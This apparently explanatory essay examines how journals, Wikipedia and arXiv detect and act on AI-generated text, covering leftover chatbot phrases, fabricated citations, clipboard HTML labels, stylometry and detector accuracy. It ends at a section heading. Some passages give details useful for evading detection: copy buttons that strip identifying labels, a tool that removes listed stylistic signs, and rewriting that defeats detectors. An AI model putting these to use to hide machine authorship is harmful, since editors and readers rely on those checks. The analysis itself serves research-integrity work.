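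Glynn agrees that most AI text may already be undetectable, and compares it to dark matter. Physicists study visible matter even though most matter is invisible, and in Glynn's view publishers should likewise enforce their rules at least where they can detect a violation. If they ignore even an obvious case, authors will conclude that they need not declare AI use. Glynn takes the treatment of conflicts of interest as a model. Research institutions used to treat these as disqualifying, but later let researchers disclose them and punished those who did not, which gave researchers good reason to be open.

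The comparison works only if there is a realistic chance of being caught. A drug company's payments to a researcher leave records elsewhere, but a deleted chatbot phrase usually leaves none. Disclosure is not yet normal. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that only 76 of more than 75,000 papers declared AI writing tools. But publishers have corrected so few of the known cases that this figure is a poor test of what enforcement could achieve.

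Enforcement could also backfire, as Glynn recognises. Authors who fear exposure may spend their time removing telltale phrases instead of checking whether the content is true. Without the leftover phrase, the nonexistent references in the *PLOS ONE* paper might never have come to light. This is a good reason for journals that find such a phrase to examine the whole paper, and not simply delete the best clue they have.

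In an interview with Bradford in *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, Glynn called on publishers to retract clear cases faster and to remove ambiguities from their rules, such as exemptions for "light editing", which has no clear boundary. He does not see the low rate of disclosure as an argument for detection software. Outside the journals, arXiv and Wikipedia already have rules for acting on leftover chatbot text.

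The argument becomes more heated when the phrases are merely fashionable. Stephen Vainker, a British schoolteacher with a doctorate, looks for stock phrases that became common in education research after 2023. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘AI slop’ in education research ‘or lose teacher trust’* (2026) reports that he highlighted suspect phrases in more than 100 papers in journals affiliated with the British Educational Research Association (BERA). Vainker writes in *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement* that about 40 retractions, a few of which may have been corrections, followed across four journals. But BERA called his approach "ethically problematic" and said it had found some of the problems independently.

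Vainker finds the ethical complaint absurd, and the number of retractions suggests that his suspicions were often justified. But the retractions don't establish how reliable the phrases are on their own, particularly if the journals had other evidence. An editor who finds "as an AI language model" in a paper can reasonably demand an explanation from its authors on that basis alone. Stock phrases are a stylistic signal, and people pick them up from one another, so an editor would need to know how often people who have never used a chatbot write a given phrase before demanding an explanation for it.

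## Wikipedia and arXiv rules that act on leftovers

Volunteers write Wikipedia and enforce its rules, and volunteer moderators screen papers for arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their work before peer review. Neither group has time to investigate every suspicious text, so both had to decide in advance what evidence is strong enough to act on. They mainly chose leftover chatbot text and fabricated references. Wikipedia's editors have since added broader rules and tools, whose results are less certain.

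### Speedy deletion

Editors of the English Wikipedia normally discuss a proposed deletion for a week. An administrator can delete a few kinds of page, such as those written to harass their subject, without waiting for a discussion. In August 2025 editors added a criterion, known as G15, for deleting machine-written pages this way.

*WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, from a group of Wikipedia editors who track down machine-written text, explains that G15 originally covered a page only if nothing but a language model could plausibly have produced it and it was safe to assume that nobody had properly reviewed it. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes two signs that administrators could act on. One was a chatbot's remark to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other was a citation of a paper that doesn't exist or has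 nothing to do with the subject, such as beetle research in an article on computer science.

A leftover remark satisfies both conditions, because a person who had read the page would have deleted it. Style can satisfy only the first, and not reliably. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* notes that only the most objective signs on its list are enough for speedy deletion under G15. Under the deletion policy, as quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, features such as an overuse of "moreover" "should not, on their own, serve as the sole basis" for a decision. This caution makes sense for a procedure without a discussion, because two administrators may disagree about whether a page's prose sounds like a chatbot's, while anyone can check whether it contains "Up to my last training update".

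Editors' own judgement is also less reliable than it may seem. *Signs of AI writing* cites research in which heavy users of language models recognised AI-written articles about 90% of the time, and concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably made one mistake. A larger share of tags would be wrong if few pages are machine-written. If an expert judges both human and machine text correctly 90% of the time, and one page in 20 is machine-written, then out of 1,000 pages the expert would correctly tag 45 and wrongly tag 95, so about two thirds of the tags would be wrong. Editors mostly examine pages that already look suspicious, which improves the odds by an unknown amount.

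The irrelevant citation is the weaker of G15's original signs. A contributor to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, searched Wikipedia for the titles of the papers numbered 1 to 1,000 in the medical database PubMed. After using Claude to discard any citation that could plausibly be relevant, the contributor still found hundreds of affected articles and blamed language models. Some of these citations may instead come from the flaw in Wikipedia's editing software that led people to cite a paper on rat livers in a list of Disney films. An administrator would need to check when the citation appeared and what else the same editor had added.

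Editors don't have to delete a page that meets the criterion. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* advises them to use G15 when the page isn't worth keeping, for instance because its subject is too obscure, and otherwise to rewrite it or cut it to a stub.

Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 (2026) write in *Again and Again*, a report in The Signpost, that by August 2026 editors had broadened the criterion to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added more technical indicators. The editor who closed the discussion noted that it left some doubt about how to treat computer code and templates. The new wording no longer mentions human review, perhaps because Wikipedia had by then banned most generated text, reviewed or not.

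### The 2026 ban and the edit filters

That ban dates from March 2026. The previous guideline prohibited only using a model to write a new article from scratch, so it did not cover pasting generated paragraphs into an existing one. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported a ban on both uses. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles from other languages.

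Wikipedia therefore permits light AI editing, which makes its ban harder to enforce than a complete one. A leftover button label could come from a permitted copyedit, as the *Toxins* authors said theirs did. The guideline also acknowledges that some people naturally write like a model, so reviewers should not rely on style alone.

Wikipedia editors have also automated some of the searching with edit filters, which check each edit against conditions that editors have set and log the matches. A filter for possible AI-generated text began on 5 December 2025, and one for possible AI-sourced citations began on 16 September 2026.

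The German Wikipedia has a filter for links that carry ChatGPT's tracking tag. A matching citation can be innocent, since the tag may show only that the chatbot found the source. On Wikimedia Phabricator's *Revisit HTML included in pastes from popular LLMs*, a page where Wikipedia's software developers discuss their work, one participant described adding such links to unsourced sentences, but only after checking that the source is reliable and supports the sentence, as Wikipedia's editors are expected to do.

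### Removing the rest of an editor's work

Someone who pastes one chatbot answer into Wikipedia has often pasted others, and usually not all of them contain leftover chatbot text. By June 2026 Wikipedia had a guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, that allows editors to undo a series of one person's contributions without reviewing each one.

Editors can remove a person's edits if that person has been blocked for AI use, has become inactive, or has admitted using AI and agreed to a clean-up. Otherwise, editors must first agree on a noticeboard that removal is appropriate. Anyone under an active block first gets time to appeal, usually about a week. The edits must also match, in timing and pattern, edits that editors have already judged very likely to be machine-written. Edits from before 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, are very unlikely to qualify.

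An editor can propose deleting an article if the person was its only significant contributor. If nobody objects within five days, an uninvolved administrator checks that the conditions are met and deletes the article. Under the presumptive removal guideline, anyone can restore removed text if they take responsibility for it by checking all of it against its sources and fixing any errors.

In Bayesian terms, the guideline raises the starting odds that an editor's other text is AI-written. An ordinary paragraph by an unknown editor is probably human, but it becomes much more suspect if the same editor pasted a chatbot's apology into another article that afternoon. Applying the guideline catches more AI text, but some of the removed edits will be human-written. An editor who had worked honestly for years before trying a chatbot could lose good work if others misjudged when the chatbot use began.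 Removed edits can be restored, but only if a volunteer is willing to check every source.

### Detecting a paste from a chatbot

LLM Paste Check looks for evidence earlier, while someone is still editing. It has been on by default on the English Wikipedia since 24 September 2026 and on the other language editions since 8 October.

A web page consists of words and HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display them. When someone copies part of a chatbot's answer, the browser usually puts both the words and the HTML on the clipboard. The HTML can include labels that readers never see, which the chatbot's programmers use to manage the page. In November 2024, for instance, text copied from ChatGPT carried labels that recorded whether the user or the chatbot had written the message, and which model had produced it.

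When the person pastes the text into Wikipedia's visual editor, the software searches the HTML for labels on its list. If it finds one, it highlights the passage and warns that it may be AI-generated. The person can then remove the text or keep it. The labels normally disappear when the editor converts the passage into Wikipedia's own format, so readers can't look for them in the published article.

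The check misses many pastes. The copy buttons in ChatGPT and Claude put only plain text on the clipboard, without the labels that identify its source, although Gemini's button preserved them. Copying part of a single paragraph also usually leaves the labels out. Volunteers who tried an early version reported more gaps on Wikimedia Phabricator's *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*. On a phone, pasting from the keyboard's clipboard did not trigger the warning, and after a long paste the warning could appear off-screen. Another tester found that choosing to remove the text sometimes left bullet points and quotations behind.

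The developers knew the check would miss cases but thought it worthwhile because it could make newcomers pause and show experienced editors which changes to examine first. It can do this without catching most cases, but frequent false alarms would make it less useful for both groups. Searching for a specific label makes false alarms unlikely. The label can't show who composed the words, though, since a person may paste back their own paragraph after a chatbot has only proofread it.

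The labels also change quickly. The table compares what the developers found in November 2024 with what they found by March 2026.

| Chatbot | Labels in November 2024 | Labels by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | `data-message-author-role`, `data-message-id`, `data-message-model-slug` | `data-start`, `data-end` |
| Gemini | `data-sourcepos` | `data-path-to-node` |
| Claude | `whitespace-pre-wrap break-words` | `font-claude-response-body` |

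None of the 2024 labels appears in the later list, so a tool that nobody had updated would probably have stopped working within 16 months. ChatGPT's labels became weaker evidence, because the early ones named the model and the later ones look like something any programmer might use. Claude's became stronger, changing from general formatting instructions to a label containing its name. The developers had suspected that Gemini's 2024 label came from a widely used software library, in which case other websites could produce it.

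According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Identify pastes from popular LLMs*, the developers shelved the idea after investigating it in 2024 because they concluded that chatbots' HTML was more likely to change than that of ordinary document editors. The labels were no more stable by 2026, but editors were struggling with the volume of generated text, and one who pasted some as a test had received an irrelevant warning about plagiarism. The developers went ahead, expecting to update the list perhaps once a quarter.

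### Why editors tag a page

Editors still have to spot whatever these tools miss. When they suspect that a page contains generated text but don't want to delete it, they can add a warning banner with an optional reason. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) covers all 11,882 of these banners that editors placed between October 2024 and September 2026, on 11,780 pages. About half (6,046) included a reason. Reasons were rare before December 2025, so the evidence of change over time covers only about ten months.

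Three coders labelled each distinct reason with the features it mentioned, and the team then grouped the labels into five kinds. Some reasons were based on features of the text, such as its vocabulary, structure or errors. Others were based on its content, its author, or only a vague impression that it sounded like AI. Still others referred to something outside the page, such as *Signs of AI writing*, a detector's result or the noticeboard where the cleanup group discusses cases.

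Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons citing a feature of the text fell from roughly 80% to under 20%, while the share pointing to an outside resource rose above 80%. At first editors mostly linked to *Signs of AI writing*, which describes features a reader can look for, but from July they mostly linked to the noticeboard. Of the 1,801 reasons that cited the noticeboard, 1,475 contained only a link to it.

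A noticeboard discussion may contain a careful examination of one person's edits, and linking to it saves editors from writing the same explanation on dozens of pages, so the shift does not mean that they had stopped reading the text. The shift also came soon after the presumptive removal guideline, under which editors should link to such a discussion when they remove text. Morgenstern and colleagues did not test for a connection, but both practices move attention from a page to the person who wrote it.

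The 11,882 tags represent far fewer independent opinions, and hundreds of them may rest on a single judgement. Although 797 editors placed tags, the three most active placed 70% of those that the researchers could trace to an editor. These three were the first to adopt the practice of giving only a link, and other editors followed about two months later. When the researchers left the three out, the same trend appeared later and at a lower level, so the practice was not limited to them.

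The tags also don't show how often editors are right. Morgenstern and colleagues chose to study why people suspect a text, and did not check whether a model had written it. Anyone who treated the tagged articles as known AI-written text, for example to train a detector, would copy the editors' mistakes.

The researchers also surveyed high school and college students in Vermont, and the answers are a good argument against a universal list of stylistic signs. In the 74 surveys, students often described AI writing as neutral and unemotional, while Wikipedia's editors complained that it was promotional and too enthusiastic. Both groups seem to have noticed writing that was wrong for its setting. A friend's message should have more feeling in it than an encyclopedia article, so the same rule would not work for both.

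Publishing such a list also helps people who want to hide AI use. By November 2026, a tool that removes the features listed in *Signs of AI writing* from text had more than 63,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Wikipedia's editors had foreseen that tidying the prose could make AI text harder to detect while leaving false statements in place, so they ask readers not to treat the signs as faults to fix.

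### Fake sources and style in the same articles

Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and others to edit Wikipedia, offers the best chance to compare the two kinds of evidence on the same texts. In 2025 it used the Pangram detector to check all 3,078 new articles created through its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, none from before ChatGPT's release. About half of its staff then spent a month reading the 178 articles and checking their sources, as *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes.

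The staff had expected to find many invented references, but only 7% of the articles, or about 12, had any. An administrator who looked only for invented references would have missed the other 166 or so. More than two thirds, at least 119, cited real sources that did not support what the articles said. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence.

Style was therefore a much better guide than fake references to which articles needed attention. But staff reviewed only the articles that Pangram had flagged, so they couldn't tell how many unflagged ones had invented sources. They also didn't count leftover remarks or citation codes, and fabricated references are only a rough substitute for those. Human students misread sources too, so without a similar check of unflagged articles, it is unclear how much of the two thirds is due to chatbots.

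Wiki Education then began checking its participants' edits in near real time. This produced 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, only 314 of them for live articles. Most were for drafts and exercises, where Pangram sometimes wrongly flagged bibliographies and outlines. A few drafts triggered alerts because a participant had copied a passage that someone else had generated with AI and added to Wikipedia.

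According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff do not treat a flag as proof of AI use. They remove the flagged text from the live article and ask the participant to show which passage of the source supports each claim. If the participant can, the text may return. A wrongly flagged student loses some time but does not have to prove who wrote the text, which is usually impossible.

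The share of student work that Pangram flagged has fallen to just above 10% since these checks began. The organisation sees this as a sign that its guidance is working, and it may well be. But it also says it has no good way to measure what Pangram misses, so some of the decline could come from students using newer models or tools that disguise the text.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 arXiv announced a penalty for authors who submit a model's output without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, said the penalty would apply when a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" of this, 404 Media reported. The author would be banned for one year and could afterwards post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had already accepted.

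Dietterich's examples were references to papers that do not exist and a model's remarks to its user. The remarks included an offer to change a summary and an instruction under a table to "fill it in with the real numbers from your experiments".

arXiv's rule suits leftover chatbot text better than Wikipedia's ban does. arXiv doesn't forbid authors to use language models, so it need not establish how much of a paper a model wrote. It only has to show that the authors did not check the result, and a leftover instruction to insert real data shows that. An invented reference is slightly less clear, since people get references wrong too. Stylistic signals would be of little use, because even if a detector showed that a model had polished every sentence, the authors could still have checked them all.

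arXiv uses software to identify suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about those it misses. ChatAI, a news site, reports that a section chair must confirm what a moderator has found before a ban takes effect. Authors can appeal, according to Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin, who studies research fraud and supports the ban as a measure against paper mills.

In July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat more flexible system to CERN Courier (2026). A suspended author can request reinstatement after the year ends. Depending on the reason for the suspension, the author may then have to submit peer-reviewed work, but arXiv typically lifts that condition after three such papers. arXiv holds co-authors jointly responsible only if they agreed to appear on the paper. For a collaboration of thousands, it would leave the main sanction to the collaboration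 and might suspend only the member who posted the paper.

Some academics consider a year too long for a first offence. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared it to a death penalty for speeding. He argued that a scholar who lets a chatbot produce the references may be careless without being dishonest. Many of his colleagues disagreed, some abusively.

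Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he cites an estimate that authors will post thousands of papers with invented references on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer any appeal. If they pursued only a few cases, most offenders would go unpunished and the threat would deter hardly anyone.

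A rough calculation suggests that arXiv might be able to handle the number of cases. The Next Web reports that in early 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 contained a fabricated reference. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, so the same rate would mean about 146 cases a month. The true rate in arXiv's fields could be several times higher, but staff and moderators already dealt with nearly 9,000 support requests that month, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Richardson's doubts are still reasonable, because a disputed ban takes much more work than a routine request, and someone first has to find the bad references among probably more than a million good ones a month.

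Enforcement figures would help settle the question, but arXiv does not appear to have published any. In July, Sigurðsson mentioned suspensions and the strain on moderators but gave no count. He also said that testing and installing detection tools was a bigger difficulty than a lack of them, because authors adapt and each tool soon becomes outdated. Wikipedia's developers have the same problem with clipboard labels.

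Since 1 October arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month, in any field, and rejected papers count towards the limit. The rule requires no evidence of AI use, so moderators don't have to decide who or what wrote a paper, but it restricts productive, careful researchers as much as careless ones. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv still received about 42,000 new papers in October, more than in September.

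## Tests of stylistic detection on undisguised text

Wikipedia and arXiv rarely act on style alone. Whether they are too cautious depends partly on how well software and readers recognise undisguised machine text. In recent tests, the best of them do very well on text that a model wrote from scratch, but much worse on a person's draft that a model has revised. Some freely available detectors flag almost everything, including papers from before ChatGPT.

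### Counting words

Literary scholars developed stylometry before language models existed, to settle disputes over who wrote a play or an essay. They found that very common words such as "the", "and" and "but" were often the most useful, because a writer uses them at fairly steady rates whatever the subject, unlike a word such as "whale".

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a simple measure of the difference between two styles, now known as Burrows's Delta. The analyst takes the *n* most common words in a reference collection and works out each word's average rate and its standard deviation, which measures how much the rate varies between texts. A word's rate in a particular text then becomes a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of texts A and B:

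Delta(A, B) = (|z₁(A) − z₁(B)| + … + |zₙ(A) − zₙ(B)|) / n

This invented example uses three words, with rates per 1,000 words.

| Word | Average (standard deviation) | Disputed essay | Model's essays | Student's earlier essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 (8) | 64 | 68 | 56 |
| and | 30 (5) | 36 | 35 | 27 |
| but | 5 (2) | 3 | 2 | 7 |

The disputed essay has z-scores of 0.5, 1.2 and −1.0. The model's are 1.0, 1.0 and −1.5, so the gaps are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5, and Delta, their mean, is 0.4. For the student's earlier work, Delta is 1.6. The essay is closer to the model's style, although a real analysis would compare the frequencies of a hundred words or more. Delta only ranks the candidates the analyst supplies, so if a friend of the student wrote the essay, either the model or the student would still rank as closer.

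Newer stylometric detectors use more kinds of features. Software can label each word by part of speech and count the sequences, which picks up habits such as long strings of nouns. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a system with 44 features, including the share of words that appear only once, the variation in sentence length, and how much a text shrinks when compressed, since predictable text shrinks more. A program then learns from labelled examples which combinations of features distinguish machine text.

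### Measuring how predictable a text is

Detectors in the second family use a language model to compute the probability it would have assigned to each token in a text. Machine text tends to consist of tokens with high probabilities, so the simplest detector averages the logarithms of these probabilities and flags texts with a high average. This method tends to wrongly flag plain human writing and to miss machine text on unusual subjects.

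DetectGPT compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. It first calculates the log-probability of the original passage. Another model then replaces a few short stretches of wording, many times over, and the detector calculates the log-probability of each variant. The result is the probability curvature:

curvature = (log-probability of the original − average for the variants) / standard deviation of the variants

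Almost any change to a model's own text tends to make it less probable to that model, while changes to a person's text usually make less difference on average. If a machine passage has a log probability of −200 and its variants average −215 with a standard deviation of 5, the curvature is the difference of 15 divided by 5, or 3. A human passage might score −260 against an average of −262, which gives a curvature of 0.4 with the same standard deviation. Fast-DetectGPT gets a similar measure with less computation by comparing each token with others the model could have produced at that point, instead of generating whole variants.

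Binoculars uses two related models. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model finds the other model's predictions at the same points, which indicates how much surprise the context would produce anyway. The score is a ratio of their logarithms, and a low one suggests a machine:

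score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

If the cross-perplexity is 16, a machine text with a perplexity of 8 scores 0.75, and a human text with a perplexity of 32 scores 1.25. A story that a chatbot writes on request about a capybara astrophysicist may also have a perplexity of 32, so perplexity alone could not distinguish it from the human text. But the odd subject also makes the models' predictions diverge, and if this raises the cross-perplexity to 64, the story scores only 0.83.

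### Trained classifiers

Most commercial detectors belong to a third family. Their makers train a neural network on many texts labelled "human" or "machine", adjusting it until its labels match the given ones. They don't specify which features the network should use, and its output usually doesn't show which ones led to a label.

According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), GPTZero is a network of this kind, trained on human text and the output of several models, and it labels a text "ai", "mixed" or "human". Pangram's developers train their network on human texts paired with closely matching machine texts, so that it can't identify machine text by subject alone. They also look for examples it gets wrong and train it further on those. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025),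 Pangram divides a document into segments and scores each one before giving an overall label.

A trained classifier can learn subtle patterns, but it depends on its training examples. If a company releases a model that writes differently, the classifier's developers have to collect that model's output and retrain on it.

### Where the signals come from

Models choose words by probability, and each company's training shapes those probabilities differently. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* that models differ slightly but consistently in how often they use certain words and parts of speech. Models from the same family often shared the same pattern. A detector trained on one model easily recognised text from other models in the same family but did poorly on text from an unrelated model, so it had learned one family's style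 rather than a general machine style.

The stylistic signs of AI text also change over time. Terčon and Dobrovoljc (2025), in *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text*, surveyed 44 studies, more than half of which used GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The studies found that machine text was more formal and impersonal than human text, with more nouns, more uses of "and", and fewer uses of "but" and "I". Nearly all the studies that measured vocabulary found it less varied in machine text, but in 2026 Shan and colleagues found it more varied. Measures of variety depend on text length, so differences in method could explain some of the disagreement, but a detector that treated a limited vocabulary as a sign of AI would have failed on Shan and colleagues' machine texts.

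The use of em dashes in machine text has changed even more visibly. Early studies in the survey found fewer dashes in machine text than in human text. *The Last Fingerprint* reports 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, but only 1.4 for the newer GPT-5.4. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2, with a range of 0.3 to 17.1. A reader who treated em dashes as proof of AI authorship would therefore be more likely to suspect some of the human essays than GPT-5.4's text.

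*The Last Fingerprint* traces language models' habit of using em dashes to Markdown, which is common in the text used to train them. Markdown uses dashes for list items and dividing lines, so a model may learn that a dash marks a boundary between ideas. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops headings and bullet points but can keep em dashes because they are ordinary punctuation. Later training to make the model a helpful assistant then strengthens or weakens the habit.

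To test the theory that chatbots' use of dashes comes from Markdown, E. M. Freeburg asked twelve models for essays with and without an instruction to avoid Markdown. The instruction removed nearly all the formatting. GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 dashes per 1,000 words, as the theory predicts, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 9.1 to 0.2, and two Llama models used none under either condition. The only evidence that the habit exists before the later training is four dashes in 8,186 words from one small Llama model. Markdown may well contribute, but so could the nineteenth-century books that another writer, Sean Goedecke, has suggested as the source. The evidence that companies' models differ is much stronger than the evidence for why they do.

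### Short samples and the PAN competitions

Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, tested whether word and grammar counts could distinguish human from machine text in passages of ten sentences. They took human summaries from Wikipedia and asked models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and 3 to write about the same terms. Programs built from decision trees distinguished the human texts from each kind of machine text with 79% to 100% accuracy, reaching 98% for GPT-4. The machine texts were more grammatically uniform and overused certain words.

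This shows that ten sentences could be enough to detect AI authorship in one kind of text in 2023 or 2024. The models that wrote the text are now obsolete, and the programs had trained on encyclopedia entries by those same models, an advantage that a teacher with an unfamiliar essay doesn't have.

PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, uses more varied material. Its 2025 test mixed essays, news and nineteenth-century fiction with machine versions from 14 models. The organisers had told some of the models to write like a seven-year-old or to imitate Yoda's word order. The winner among 24 detectors wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts and missed 1.8% of machine ones, according to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025).

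A second contest that year required entrants to distinguish six kinds of authorship, including human text that a model had polished and machine text that a person had edited. *Overview of the "Voight-Kampff" Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of 21 systems had an F1 of 0.65. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are right, and a perfect system scores 1. Many disclosure rules depend on these distinctions, so this lower score may matter more to an editor than the 0.6% achieved by the first contest's winner.

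For 2026 the organisers told the models to imitate a particular human author and warned entrants to expect new models and unfamiliar disguises (PAN, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, 2026). Condrey's system combined the 44 features with a trained network and word counts. It had an AUROC of 0.979 on the 2025 test set and 0.891 on the 2026 one, where it finished seventh. The lower score doesn't show how much imitation affected detection, because the test changed in other ways too.

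A detector with an excellent AUROC can still have a badly placed threshold. On the practice data, a simple word-counting program that PAN supplied for comparison had an AUROC of 0.996. In the organisers' sample output, which has the same scores, 66 of 1,277 human texts (5.2%) were wrongly flagged and 27 of 2,312 machine texts were missed. The weaker detector in Schnell's example had about the same false-positive rate, and most of its flags were wrong at 1% prevalence.

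### Tests of commercial detectors

Independent researchers usually find that GPTZero and Pangram make few mistakes on text written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both detectors correctly labelled all 200 human texts and every text from three recent models. However, a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts could still make no errors on a sample of 200. The human texts also came from a public benchmark that the detectors' makers may already have used.

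*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports a larger audit of Pangram. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, which suggests a true false-positive rate of at most about 0.11%, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The researchers also submitted abstracts that models had rewritten, 400 for each model version. Pangram labelled many of these as fully human. It missed the most in health sciences (45.2%) and the fewest in social sciences (26.5%), with life sciences (33.4%) and physical sciences (31.4%) in between. The share it missed also varied greatly by model version, which fits Ren and colleagues' finding that Pangram recognised only about a third of GPT-5.4's texts.

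In the health sciences, Pangram's recall of about 55% and one false flag in 5,000 give a likelihood ratio of roughly 2,700, or about 500 at the highest plausible false-positive rate. The higher figure approaches the 5,000 assumed earlier for a leftover phrase. A flag on a research abstract can therefore be strong evidence that a model was involved, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that none was. The same ratio may not hold for poems or lab reports.

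The false positive rate also depends on which labels count as a detection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives when it counted only the "AI" labels of GPTZero and Pangram. Also counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. Applicants submit several essays each, so the chance of wrongly flagging at least one of an applicant's essays is higher than the rate for a single essay.

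Agreement between detectors is a weaker check. Researchers in the newspaper study ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI. GPTZero gave the same label to 490 of the human-labelled articles but only 392 of the AI-labelled ones, even with its "mixed" labels counted as AI. The other 108 AI-labelled articles include AI text that GPTZero missed, human text that Pangram wrongly flagged, or both, but nobody can tell which without knowing who wrote them.

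### Readers who use chatbots often

Some people can detect AI-generated text as well as good software can. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are effective and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, hired readers to judge whether 300 nonfiction articles were AI-generated and to explain each decision. People had written half the articles, and the other half came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro. Readers who seldom used chatbots did little better than guessing. Five readers who often used them for writing were far more accurate, even without training or feedback. Their majority vote misclassified only one article.

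Voting accounts for part of that result. Wikipedia's editors cite 90% accuracy for heavy users. If five readers are each that accurate and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong about 0.9% of the time, or on two or three articles in 300. A teacher judging alone doesn't have this protection, and few institutions can pay five people to read every essay.

In their explanations, the readers most often mentioned words that chatbots favour. They also cited predictable sentence patterns, such as lists of three and "not only … but also", error-free grammar, quotations in which every speaker sounded the same, and tidy, optimistic endings that repeated the article's points. They considered whether the piece contained anything original, too. Several of these cues depend on understanding the whole article, which counting words doesn't capture. However, the models date from 2024, and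 readers who learned those models' habits may need to learn new ones.

General-purpose models can also judge whether a text is machine-written. In another PAN contest, Condrey asked Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether a person or a machine had written each solution to a problem, and used a stylometric program to settle disagreements. The combination had an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for a program that relied on 30 measured features. That program's training texts were about mathematics, while most of the test was about business and finance. One of its original features was the presence of the heading "Final Answer", which appeared in 94% of the relevant training texts and in none of the test texts.

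### Human text that a model has rewritten

Accuracy drops sharply when a person writes a text and a model rewords it. Perrone and Romano built their ARB benchmark to measure this. They took 1,800 human texts, split equally among news articles, short stories and web pages. For each one, a model wrote its own text, rewrote the human original, and rewrote its own text. The table shows what share of each kind of text three detectors caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

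| Detector | Model's own text | Model's text, rewritten by the model | Human text, rewritten by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | not given here | 12.2% |

The middle column shows that detectors still recognized the model's own text fairly well after it was rewritten, so the results can't be explained by any rewriting confusing detectors. Something in the human original seems to remain after the model rewords it. The models also changed the two kinds of text by different amounts, which explains part of the gap. The four small models all date from before 2025.

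These detectors can rate text from newer models as more human than text written by people. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, had two 2026 models rewrite 38 passages from US government agencies in a deliberately stereotypical chatbot style, with long sentences and frequent use of "Furthermore". Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, worse than guessing, because they tended to rate the human originals as more machine-like than the rewrites. One possible reason is that both relied on Falcon, a 2023 model whose predictions may no longer match the way newer models write. On a larger set that included these passages, a general-purpose decision model called Jev had an AUROC of 0.943 for the rewrites, but at its default threshold it also labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

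Some detectors wrongly classify human writing as AI-generated after light AI editing. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.AI, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged 8% of human articles. After the models Mistral or Gemma-3 had lightly polished the articles, it flagged 88%. A University of Notre Dame study, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), likewise found many flags on lightly edited abstracts but none on the originals from 2013 to 2015.

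Such a flag correctly indicates that a model changed the wording, but whether it is a mistake depends on the publisher's rules. If they permit language polishing, the flag points to an author who has done nothing wrong, and lowering the false-positive rate on text written without a model won't help that author.

### Professional editing, non-native writers and formal prose

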